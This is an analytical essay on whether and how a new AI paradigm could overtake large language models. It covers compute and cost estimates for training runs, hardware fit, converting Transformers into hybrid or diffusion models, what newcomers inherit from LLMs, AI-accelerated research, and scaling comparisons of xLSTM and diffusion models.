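| Training run | FLOP | H100s needed for a month | Runs per month, Colossus 2 | Runs per month, 20 million H100s |
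|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2×10²² | 20 | 75,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Greenblatt's figure | 3×10²³ | 300 | 5,000 | 67,000 |
| Lifetime estimate | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2×10²⁵ | 20,000 | 75 | 1,000 |
| Top of the lifetime range | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 15 | 200 |
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 500,000 | 3 | 40 |

The GPT-4 row roughly agrees with a published count. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates how many such runs the largest site could do per month in December 2025. If that number doubled every seven months, it would have roughly tripled since then.

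A lifetime-scale run doesn't need one of the largest sites. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By the same arithmetic, it could do about 100 such runs a month.

At its peak, one H100 matches Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so 20 million of them could run 20 million human-speed minds once the system is trained, if memory were no obstacle. At 10¹⁴ per mind, in line with Byrnes's expectation, they could run 200 million, and at 10¹⁷ only 200,000.

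### What a run costs

Greenblatt expected his 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3×10²³ FLOP to fall to around $30,000 in five years. So far the price has fallen for buyers of chips but risen for renters. Performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI*. Over a year and a half, that 1.8-fold improvement would lower the cost to about $110,000. But Epoch AI also reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year. Someone renting the same chips as in 2025 would now pay about $260,000.

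Scaling these prices gives $7,000 to $17,000 for Byrnes's run and $370,000 to $870,000 for a whole lifetime. These estimates may be somewhat low, because Greenblatt's figure implies about a dollar per hour of H100 time at the speed assumed in the table, which was cheap even in 2025. However, 8-bit arithmetic would halve the number of hours. Even if every price doubled, a graduate student with a grant could still afford Byrnes's run. The failed runs would probably cost more in total than the successful one, since someone looking for a new algorithm might need hundreds of attempts.

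### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess shows how large a hardware overhang can get. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with hundreds of custom chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In 2020 Michael Hippke estimated that a modern version of the chess program Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a 486 running at 100 MHz, an ordinary home computer from 1994. The better software had the same effect as about 100 times more computing power, or ten years of hardware progress. So three years before Deep Blue's win, many people had a computer at home that could have beaten Kasparov with the right program.

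At Christiano's request, Hippke later tried the opposite, running an engine from the mid-1990s on modern hardware. The new hardware made the engine much stronger but didn't make up for its weaker algorithm. It was still hundreds of Elo points behind a current engine on the same machine.

However, this overhang never produced a jump. Programmers improved their engines bit by bit, and the home computer needed to beat a champion got cheaper every year. Improving the engines also required fast hardware. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change over thousands of games on volunteers' computers, and have played billions of games this way. Someone in 1994 could have run Stockfish but would have had almost no chance of developing it. A new learning algorithm could likewise need little compute to run but a lot to find, which would favor companies with large clusters over a small group.

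Hippke also found that neural-network engines lose more strength on slow computers than the older kind do, so which algorithm is better can depend on the machine.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is the best idea. Her main example is neural networks, which became practical only when researchers ran them on GPUs, chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google trained a large image network on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. A year later, a team at Stanford and Nvidia trained one of about the same size on three machines with GPUs.

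If Hooker is right, the stock of chips is much less useful to some methods than to others. LLMs suit it very well. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a Transformer as a sequence of matrix multiplications with simpler operations in between. Chip designers have built their products around this structure. Google's first AI chip, the TPU, ran neural networks 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

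Matrix multiplication is fast because a chip can use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, including the results. When n is 4,096, that is about 2,700 operations for every number moved. An H100's memory can deliver about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers per second, so the chip must do about 600 operations per number to reach its peak speed, which a large matrix multiplication easily allows. Adding two long lists takes only one operation for every three numbers moved, so the chip runs at about 0.06% of its peak speed.

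The matrices should also be dense, meaning that the chip uses every number in them. In a brain, only a small share of neurons are active at any moment. A program that imitated this by skipping inactive neurons would avoid most of the arithmetic, but it would have to fetch scattered numbers from all over memory, which could easily take a GPU longer than the arithmetic it skipped. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem by skipping whole blocks, so each expert remains a dense matrix.

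### Rebuilding a method to fit the GPU

Albert Gu and Tri Dao faced this problem when they developed Mamba, a state-space language model from December 2023. Like an LSTM, Mamba reads text in order and keeps a running memory of fixed size, so doubling the length of a text doubles the work, whereas in a Transformer it quadruples the work of comparing words with each other. Earlier state-space models updated their memory by the same rule at every word, which let researchers calculate all the steps at once with Fourier transforms. Mamba's rule depends on the word, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest, but researchers can no longer use Fourier transforms this way.

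To get the speed back, Gu and Dao combined the steps in pairs, then combined the pairs, and so on, so that the chip could work on many at once. They also kept the running memory in a small, fast store on the chip and recalculated some values instead of saving them. Their version ran 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard implementation of the same mathematics.

This still left the GPU's fastest circuits idle. An A100, the generation before the H100, can do 312 trillion operations per second in its matrix circuits but only 19 trillion in its general ones, and Mamba's central step used the general ones. In 2024 Dao and Gu released Mamba-2, with a simpler update rule that let them turn most of the step into matrix multiplications on chunks of text. The new step ran two to eight times as fast and made a much larger memory practical. The simpler rule was less flexible, because large parts of the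 memory now had to fade at the same rate.

Mamba-2 came out about six months after the first version, so a poor fit with GPUs doesn't have to delay a promising method for long. But Dao was already one of the best GPU programmers in the field, and the mathematics happened to allow the change. An algorithm might have no fast version on GPUs if each step depends on the one before and nobody can rearrange the computation to run in parallel. Its developers could order custom chips, but Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop, which would bring back the delay that an overhang removes.

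A poor fit with existing chips would probably stop most small groups from developing a new method, but not a rich company. If a method ran at 0.06% of a chip's peak instead of the usual 40%, it would be about 700 times slower. Byrnes's run would then need about 14,000 H100s instead of 20 for a month. That is 1% of Colossus 2, and at the prices above it would cost $5 million to $12 million. A lifetime-scale run would occupy about half of Colossus 2.

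Hooker's argument also implies that an undiscovered algorithm with a huge advantage is more likely to be one that runs badly on GPUs, because researchers have spent 15 years trying ideas that run well on them and dropping those that don't. And chips keep changing to suit the current paradigm. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that includes memory and the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But a method that needs a lot of memory for each operation, as a brain-like one might, would benefit from some of the same improvements.

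### Chips that are already busy

Few of these chips are idle. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of words that LLMs read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at busy times. Anyone developing a new method would have to take chips away from profitable work or outbid the people using them.

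How well a new method runs on existing chips hardly matters for testing it. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a lifetime-scale run needs 1,000 of them for a month, or 0.06%. It matters more for a full-scale run, because training with 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100s, or 17% of what OpenAI had.

A laboratory could probably free that many chips within days. Part of its compute goes to experiments and training, and engineers can save an unfinished run, stop it and load a different program the same day. Taking chips from paying customers would be slower and cost more. A laboratory may also have much less compute than its parent company. Google, for example, rents much of its compute to other firms or uses it for other products, so that share is not available to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

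Outsiders would have to rent chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A group could get 1,000 chips from many suppliers without attracting attention, but for 100,000 it would need a contract with one of a few large companies. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built for itself. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 300 lifetime-scale runs a month, and nobody had to build a data center to make it available to Anthropic.

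## What could a newcomer inherit from large language models?

A successor to LLMs could inherit LLM companies' chips, trained models, huge collections of text and graded exercises, specialised software, experienced staff, revenue, and AI agents that can do engineering work. Reusing these would shorten the time it spends behind LLMs. How much it can reuse depends mostly on how closely it resembles an LLM.

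### Converting a trained model

The most valuable of these assets is the trained model. Researchers can move a Transformer's knowledge into a different kind of network for a small fraction of the original training cost.

Each layer of a Transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and a feed-forward network then processes each word separately. Most conversions keep the feed-forward networks and replace attention, which takes a lot of computation on long texts, with a recurrent layer like the one in Mamba.

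The two kinds of layer are mathematically close. For each word, attention uses learned matrices to calculate a query q, a key k and a value v. Its output for word t is a weighted average of the values of all the words so far, in which the weight of word i is proportional to exp(qₜ·kᵢ). Without the exponential and the averaging, the output is a sum that the model can build up one word at a time:

oₜ = Σ (qₜ·kᵢ) vᵢ = Sₜqₜ, where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

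The recurrent layer's running memory, S, is a table of numbers that stays the same size however long the text gets. Attention and the recurrent layer both need a query, a key and a value, so the old matrices that produce them are a sensible starting point for the new layer. But modern recurrent layers also have rules for forgetting old information, and they must learn those rules from scratch.

Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, give a clear recipe, which they applied to Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

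1. **Copy the weights.** Keep the feed-forward networks as they are, and start each recurrent layer with the matrices of the attention layer it will replace.
2. **Match the layers.** Run text through the original model and train each recurrent layer separately to produce the same output as its attention layer.
3. **Choose which attention layers to keep.** Replace one layer at a time, measure how much worse the model gets at recalling facts from a text, and keep the quarter of the layers that matter most.
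4. **Match the outputs.** Assemble the new model and train all of it to give the same probabilities for the next token as the original (1 billion tokens).
5. **Fine-tune** the result on longer texts (another 1 billion tokens).

The whole process took 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the text Alibaba used to train the original models. Earlier methods of the same kind needed between about 7 billion and 400 billion tokens.

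### What a converted model keeps and loses

Chen and colleagues' converted models did well at common sense and at finding a sentence hidden in a long text, but one of them did poorly at mathematics. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) report that it averaged 6.4% on a set of tests where the original Qwen3 model averaged 58.5%. Small errors accumulate in the running memory during long answers, and a model trained only on text it didn't generate has never learned to recover from its own mistakes.

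To solve this, Raje and colleagues added a final stage in which the converted model writes its own answers. The original model then gives its probabilities for every token, and the converted model learns from the differences between those probabilities and its own. After 400 million tokens of this training, one model solved 33% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 17% after the same amount of training on fixed text.

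Removing attention completely is harder. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted Pythia-1B, a small open Transformer, into a model with no attention layers. They first trained a simplified form of attention to imitate the original, then used it as the starting point for Mamba layers. Direct distillation into Mamba failed, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) above 100. The two-stage version reached 14.01, against 13.86 for the original, after about 33 hours on eight GPUs.

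Developers can also change the order in which a model writes. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills in several words at once over repeated passes. In *Efficient-DLM*, Fu, Whalen and colleagues (2025) turned Qwen models into diffusion models by continuing their training with the new objective. Training on about 10 billion tokens recovered most of the accuracy, but they trained the final models on 300 to 500 billion so that the models could reliably fill in more words per pass.

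| Conversion | Tokens | Average score, before and after | A larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to a hybrid (Chen and colleagues) | 2.3 billion | Common sense: 58.5 to 55.9 | Finding facts in 16,000 tokens: 99.9 to 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B to a hybrid (Raje and colleagues) | 3 billion | Mathematics: 81.1 to 67.6 | A hard 2025 competition: 63.7 to 40.4 |
| MiMo-7B to a hybrid (Raje and colleagues) | 3 billion | Mathematics: 77.3 to 72.2 | The same competition: 67.9 to 47.5 |
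| Pythia-1B to Mamba (Moudgil and colleagues) | 10 billion | Perplexity: 13.86 to 14.01 | Recalling an earlier word: 42.1 to 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B to diffusion (Fu and colleagues) | 500 billion | Twelve mixed tasks: 71.6 to 71.6 | Coding: 68.5 to 67.4 |

Conversion also works on fairly large models. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) converted models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters to diffusion. Across 47 benchmarks, the larger one averaged 73.2, slightly above the 72.2 of a standard model developed from the same starting model. The smaller one averaged 64.3, compared with 65.8 for its standard counterpart, and scored 64% on a set of logic puzzles where the counterpart scored 80%.

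These experiments used from less than 0.01% to about 3% of the original number of training tokens. If the same shares held for a model that took 100 days to train, converting it on the same cluster would take between about a quarter of an hour and three days. This estimate is rough because running the original model alongside the new one takes extra compute, and nobody has published a conversion at that scale. Still, a new paradigm that can start this way could skip most of the long period in which it has the right design but almost no knowledge.

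Conversion has limits, though. The new model learns to reproduce the old one, so at first it is cheaper to run but no more capable. Chen and colleagues warn that it may also lose some of its training in following instructions and behaving safely, and say that how to restore such abilities efficiently is an open question. A company that tested only for knowledge and reasoning could miss this loss. Conversion also requires the old model's weights, so a small group can convert only models whose developers have published them, while a leading laboratory can convert its own best model.

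### The further away, the less there is to copy

The new network also has to be fairly similar to the old one. Fu and colleagues compared ways of turning the same small model into a diffusion model, training each version on 50 billion tokens. The original averaged 41.8% on six coding and mathematics tasks. A version that filled in short blocks from left to right, much as the original wrote single words, averaged 38.4%. A version that let every word depend on every other word averaged only 19.3%, and its weights had moved further from the original's. Models lost more of their original ability when the new objective forced larger changes to their weights.

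What a new network can inherit also depends on its structure. Step 2 of the recipe pairs each new layer with an old one, which is impossible if the networks have different numbers of layers. *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge* (2025) gets around this by matching layers more flexibly and converting the new network's internal signals into a form that can be compared with the old one's. For image models, *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) concludes that attention weights are specific to the kind of attention they were trained for, while feed-forward weights also work with other kinds. Developers can therefore copy the feed-forward weights but have to train the new layers to route information.

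These converted models all still predict missing or upcoming words, and they keep most of a Transformer's parts. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) cites earlier work that treats diffusion and ordinary language models as partly two ways of generating text, rather than two families of model. The experiments are good evidence about challengers that branched off recently, but they provide very little evidence about a challenger that has no layers to match or doesn't represent text as tokens.

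### Hybrids as a bridge

Developers can combine old layers with new ones. Chen and colleagues found that replacing every attention layer hardly affected common sense, but the resulting model found only 2% of the hidden facts in texts of 32,000 tokens. Keeping a quarter of the attention layers raised this to 94%. The choice of layers also mattered, since keeping the same number spaced evenly through the network gave a score of 68%.

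A hybrid also gets most of the savings. With a quarter of their attention layers left, Raje and colleagues' models needed about a quarter of the memory on texts of 128,000 tokens and could serve about twice as much text per second. Commercial developers already use the design, and Raje and colleagues name Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Nano as examples.

With hybrids, a change of paradigm might have no clear starting date. A company could replace a few layers in one model and more in the next, checking each time that customers lose nothing. The best available system would improve slightly faster than before, as Christiano expects, and the new paradigm would never appear in public as a separate, weaker product. Someone waiting for a rival to LLMs could miss one that develops inside a product still called an LLM. Something similar happened in chess when Stockfish added a neural network and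 kept its name.

A hybrid is possible only if the new part is useful inside the old system before the rest of the new system is ready. Recurrent layers easily meet this condition, but Byrnes expects that the parts of a brain-like algorithm would not.

### Data, exercises and tests

LLM developers have spent years improving their training data, and Byrnes estimates that they spend billions of dollars a year on expert-written examples alone. Any challenger that learns from text can use all of this data from the start. Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better training recipes, at least in small models, so using the existing data would remove a large part of the incumbent's lead.

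Diffusion models show how much this matters. Bie and colleagues say that diffusion models trained from scratch still perform worse than the best standard ones, and attribute much of the gap to less training data and less mature infrastructure. When they started from a standard model instead, the gap nearly disappeared. (Diffusion also seems to be harder to learn. As Fu and colleagues point out, a standard model only has to predict text from left to right, while a diffusion model has to fill gaps in any order.)

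Some data needs a new training method before a newcomer can use it. Bie and colleagues had 1.5 million pairs of better and worse answers for teaching their diffusion model what people prefer. The usual algorithm for such pairs requires the exact probability of each answer, which a diffusion model can't readily calculate, so they rewrote the algorithm to use an estimate. Rewriting it took work, but much less than collecting 1.5 million comparisons would.

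LLM companies also own large collections of tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming problems with tests, mathematics problems with known answers and simulated office software. Reinforcement learning depends on these tasks. The grader checks only the result, so a method that ignores human text could practise on them too. But developers designed the tasks for models that can already read and write. A learner starting from nothing would fail every one, so its developers would first have to add a long series of easier exercises.

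Evaluations carry over most easily. AlexNet's developers had one public test, the ImageNet contest, on which to demonstrate it, whereas developers today could run a new system on dozens in an afternoon. They would learn sooner when a method had become good, and so would the public if the developers published the results.

### Software, people and money

General tools for handling data, managing clusters and serving models would help almost any newcomer, but the fast low-level code for a particular operation may be missing. Moudgil and colleagues used Mamba-2 layers even though the original Mamba is more flexible in principle, partly because the software for the original couldn't handle a running memory of the size they needed. The original had to run slowly, one step at a time, and showed no benefit in early experiments. A promising variant of a new method could easily lose such a comparison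 because nobody has written good code for it.

Experienced staff are harder to replace than code. Relatively few people have learned to keep large training runs going, and most of them work for companies that sell LLMs. Those companies also have most of the money, which weakens one of Christiano's reasons for expecting a public warning. A start-up with a half-finished method has to show it to investors, but a team inside a large LLM company can be funded by chatbot revenue for years and needs to convince only its managers.

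### AI agents as engineers

LLMs can also do much of the work of improving their successor, by writing low-level code, trying out settings and running experiments. The best evidence of how much this helps comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

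That estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR, Anthropic also redacted most of the most informative evidence, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Still, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace.

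Estimates of how much AI helps individual people are broadly similar. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent believed AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated that if Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code, they would be 2.3 to 2.7 times as productive under one set of assumptions. But METR warned that AI-written code may be wordy and that much of it may be barely useful. Overall progress should speed up less than individual researchers do, because experiments also need chips.

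An AI speedup helps both the newcomer and the incumbent, but perhaps not equally. As an invented example, suppose the newcomer is 30 times less efficient than the incumbent. The newcomer's efficiency normally improves sixfold a year because so much easy tuning remains, while the incumbent's doubles. If AI speeds up one side's work s times, that side makes s years of normal progress in one year, so a yearly gain of g becomes gˢ.

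| Speedup from AI | Newcomer's yearly gain | Incumbent's yearly gain | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 3.1 years |
| Both sides 2 times | 36 | 4 | 1.5 years |
| Newcomer 5 times, incumbent 2 times | 7,776 | 4 | 5 months |
| Newcomer 1.4 times, incumbent 2 times | 12 | 4 | 3.0 years |

The third row seems plausible for engineering whose general form is already known. Somebody has to adapt the newcomer's code to the chips, find good settings at each size and filter the data, and a computer can measure the result of each job. METR's evidence of acceleration comes mostly from well-defined tasks like these. The incumbent's developers have already done this work and need new ideas for their next gains. Byrnes's point that such optimizations have a ceiling also favors the newcomer, which starts far below it.

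The outcome in the fourth row could happen if the new method is very unfamiliar. LLMs are trained on thousands of papers and programs about Transformers, but might have only a handful about the new method. They could also make mistakes by applying techniques that suit Transformers. Incumbents also decide how many agents and chips to assign to a rival method, and may prefer to use them on the product that earns their revenue.

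For tuning and software, the first effect is probably stronger once a serious developer has adopted the method. It is much less clear that agents would help anyone find the core idea. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the performance of the company's own coding agents as uneven, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that no AI system can yet design and develop its successor entirely by itself. So AI labour may help a new method overtake LLMs sooner after its first good result, but do little to speed up that first result.

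### A learner that doesn't imitate

Byrnes expects that the next paradigm won't learn by imitating human text. If so, it won't be able to use most of the knowledge in today's models directly.

| Asset | A new architecture that predicts text | A method that doesn't learn by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Mostly reusable | Probably useless |
| Outputs of LLMs | Reusable through distillation | Useful as reading material at best |
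| Human and synthetic text | Reusable | Disputed |
| Graded tasks | Reusable | Reusable after easier preparation |
| Evaluations | Reusable | Reusable once it can use language |
| General software, staff and money | Reusable | Mostly reusable |
| AI agents | Very useful | Useful, but less familiar with the method |

On the disputed row, Byrnes accepts that predicting people would help such a learner and objects only to imitating them. Greenblatt answers that, whether the process is called imitation or prediction, the new method will progress more gradually through the human range if human data makes it more capable at an earlier stage. He points out that LLMs trained on miscellaneous code from the internet get better at quite different tasks, and he thinks people learn from each other in a similar way, but with worse memories and far less material.

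The two positions are closer than they look, because of Byrnes's concession about prediction. If predicting people helps a brain-like learner, then the world's text could still teach it how the world works. But the learner couldn't give an expert's answer just by predicting it, as an LLM can. It would have to work out for itself how to act on what it had read, and nobody knows how long that would take.

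The history of Go gives each view a little support. DeepMind used imitation in its first strong program, and a developer who wants results this year will use whatever works now, as Greenblatt expects. But the better program that followed learned without human games, and the first program's weights would have been useless for building it. Another of Byrnes's commenters suggested a different reason for slow progress near human level. Any learner that learns from people, by whatever mechanism, may slow down once it has learned what they know.

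LLMs might also tutor such a learner. Byrnes expects training to take about two weeks. To fit 20 years of experience into that time, the learner would have to learn about 500 times faster than a person, and no human could answer its questions at that speed. Many LLMs running in parallel could come much closer, and could explain things as often as necessary. This is speculative, but tutoring would let a learner that can't copy LLMs' weights still gain knowledge from them.

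### How inheritance changes the size of a lead

Inheritance improves a newcomer's starting position, whether it would otherwise have been behind or ahead. Suppose a new method's engineering starts out 30 times worse than the incumbent's, and reusing weights, data and software reduces the gap to 1.5 times. Suppose also that a large company trains it with the same compute as its best LLM.

| Advantage of the core idea | Engineering 30 times worse | Engineering 1.5 times worse |
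|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 10 times behind (10 months) | 2 times ahead (3 months) |
| 100 times | 3 times ahead (5 months) | 67 times ahead (18 months) |

The times in brackets use Redwood Research's rate of 16-fold progress a year. In the first row, a method that would have spent most of a year catching up leads from its first full-scale run if it can inherit. Outsiders would see no weak version, though the jump would be small. In the second row, inheritance increases a lead that might have looked like a year of good progress to one that rivals would struggle to explain.

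The second row requires a method that differs enough from LLMs to be 100 times better but resembles them enough to reuse nearly everything. That combination is probably rare. The converted models in the experiments inherited a great deal, but their main advantage was that they were cheaper to run. A brain-like algorithm might have a far larger advantage, but it could inherit little more than chips, graded tasks, general software and AI labour.

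Lower running costs can still lead to greater ability. Moudgil and colleagues' converted model wrote up to 8.5 times as much text per second as the original when the input was 16,000 tokens long. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write enormous numbers of attempts, so at that speed a developer could give the converted model several times as much training for the same money. The benefit would depend on repairing the damage from conversion, which so far has been worst in long reasoning, where the extra training would matter most.

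LLMs could also inherit from the newcomer. Once customers can use a new system, rivals can train their LLMs on its answers or add its best component to a hybrid. A company that wanted to maintain a large lead would therefore have a reason to keep the system to itself, and doing so would also give the public less warning.

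## Where do today's challengers stand?

Researchers have mostly measured challengers that change the network's architecture but still learn by predicting human text. A few new companies want to change the way AI learns, for example by having it learn from its own experience. Only such a change would be a new paradigm in Byrnes's sense, because he blames the limits of LLMs on imitation learning. Researchers have made fair comparisons between several of the new architectures and Transformers, at least at small scale. The new companies have raised more than $2 billion, but nobody outside them can say how their methods compare.

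### Recurrent and state-space models

Recurrent models such as the LSTM and state-space models such as Mamba keep a running memory of fixed size, so they need much less computation than Transformers to process long texts.

The best evidence comes from xLSTM, a modern version of the LSTM. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (*xLSTM Scaling Laws*, 2025) trained 380 xLSTMs and 292 Transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 8.5×10²² FLOP. At every compute budget, the best xLSTM had a lower loss than the best Transformer. The older LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues tested were far behind Transformers, so by this measure LSTMs have caught up and moved slightly ahead.

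The xLSTM's advantage over the Transformer comes from needing less computation. Beck and colleagues found that the best models of both types had about the same loss when they had the same number of parameters. But an xLSTM's recurrent layers need fewer operations, so the same amount of computation allows a bigger model. The advantage grows with the length of the text. Given 16,000 tokens to read, an xLSTM also started its answer 30% to 50% sooner than a Transformer of the same size.

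The result is limited because the Transformers tested followed the design of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and did not use mixture-of-experts, which has made Transformers several times more efficient. The team measured only loss, which can hide a recurrent model's tendency to forget details in long texts. Several team members work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. The largest run also used about 12,000 times less compute than today's largest runs, which use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2024 study of other models with computationally efficient recurrent layers found that they scaled about as well as Transformers.

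Several companies already use hybrids of recurrent and attention layers, but the Chinese company MiniMax tried a hybrid and then returned to full attention. Seven of every eight layers in its M1 model, released in June 2025, used a form of attention that takes less compute, but M2, released that October, used full attention in every layer. MiniMax's engineers said their hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse at multi-step reasoning in larger models. No company has published a frontier-scale comparison with everything else held equal, so it is hard to tell whether this weakness is general to hybrids or specific to MiniMax's design.

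### Text diffusion models

Text diffusion models learn to restore words hidden at random. Because they fill in several words on each pass, they can write much faster than ordinary LLMs.

This speed has come at a high price in training. Researchers had long put the price at about 16 times the compute of an ordinary language model for the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check that figure and found that it depends heavily on the design and the method of scoring:

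| Diffusion model | Compute needed for equal loss, at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fills in the whole text, old scoring | 17.8 times |
| The same models, exact scoring | 12.8 times |
| Fills in blocks of 32 tokens, improved architecture | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The old scoring method gives only an upper limit on the loss, and it averages over random orders of filling in the words, which the model never uses to generate text. Exact scoring uses the model's actual order, and it removed about a third of the gap without any change to the models.

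The rest of the improvement came from changing the models. A block model finishes one block before starting the next, so it writes from left to right like an LLM, and with one-token blocks it would be an ordinary language model. So diffusion models have closed much of the gap by becoming more like LLMs. Small blocks also give up some of the speed, since the model can fill in at most one block per pass.

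More compute alone is unlikely to close the gap. Wang and colleagues fitted curves to their results, with C as training compute in FLOP:

- ordinary language model: loss = 40.95 × C^−0.0618
- diffusion over the whole text: loss = 57.87 × C^−0.0659

Diffusion's loss falls slightly faster as compute grows, but the curves don't meet until about 10³⁷ FLOP, ten billion times the compute of today's largest runs. A small error in either exponent would move that crossover by several powers of ten, and Wang and colleagues warn against trusting the curves far beyond their data. In a test at 3×10²⁰ FLOP, three times the largest budget used to fit the curves, the gap in loss between the block models and the ordinary one was almost exactly as large as predicted.

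Other kinds of diffusion do no better at this scale. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) reports that diffusion that replaces words with random ones, instead of hiding them, needs 22 times as much compute as an ordinary language model, and diffusion that adds continuous noise needs 20 times as much. Both figures rely on the older kind of scoring. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the random-word kind improved fastest with compute among the diffusion models it tested, and suggests that it could eventually overtake ordinary training. If that extrapolation holds, the method will have started behind and won at scale.

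Diffusion models are nevertheless good enough to sell. In October 2026 the start-up Inception released Mercury 3, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as the company's first model. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that Mercury 3 beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks and writes 1,068 tokens a second, four to eight times as fast as they do. Those are OpenAI's and Anthropic's small, fast models, so Mercury 3 is ahead in only one part of the market. Inception doesn't say how much compute it used, so these results don't show that diffusion models are as efficient to train as their competitors.

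### Diffusion when text is scarce

Those comparisons assume that developers have as much new text as they can use. If they have to train on the same text many times, diffusion can come out ahead.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary, autoregressive models on 25 to 100 million tokens of text. After one pass through 100 million tokens, with models sized for a single pass, diffusion had a loss of 10.65, far worse than the autoregressive loss of 7.07. The autoregressive models reached their best loss, 3.71, after about 50 passes and then began to memorize the text. The diffusion models were still improving after 500 passes, when their loss reached 3.55. Diffusion training hides different words on each pass, so the model gets a new exercise from the same text.

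The compute at which diffusion catches up depends on U, the number of distinct tokens available:

C = 192 × U^2.174

For 100 million tokens, this puts the crossover at about 5×10¹⁹ FLOP. For ten trillion tokens, which is closer to what LLM developers have, it is about 3.5×10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times the compute of today's largest training runs. A developer with 10²⁷ FLOP would do better with diffusion only if it had less than about 230 billion tokens. These are enormous extrapolations from tiny datasets, but they suggest the crossover matters more for fields with little data, such as robotics, than for general chatbots.

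*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar crossover with more text. The researchers trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times, and it overtook an ordinary model with the same settings. The crossover came later with more or better data and earlier with larger models.

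The trouble is that the same settings may not have been fair settings. Both teams used a common value for weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small and so discourages it from memorizing. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with much stronger weight decay:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
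|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Better tuning of the old method removed most of diffusion's lead. Some of the lead may remain, because Xu and colleagues scored the diffusion models in the old way, which overstates their loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly attributes most of diffusion's advantage to the hidden words, and finds that ordinary models can do as well or better if developers add random disturbances to their training.

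LLM developers can also copy the useful part of diffusion. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small ordinary model on 75 million tokens, sometimes replacing words at random, reversing the text or having the model predict a word beyond the next one. These changes lowered its best loss from 4.015 to 3.805, and the finished model still writes from left to right like any other LLM. If text runs short, LLMs may be able to absorb diffusion's main advantage before diffusion models overtake them.

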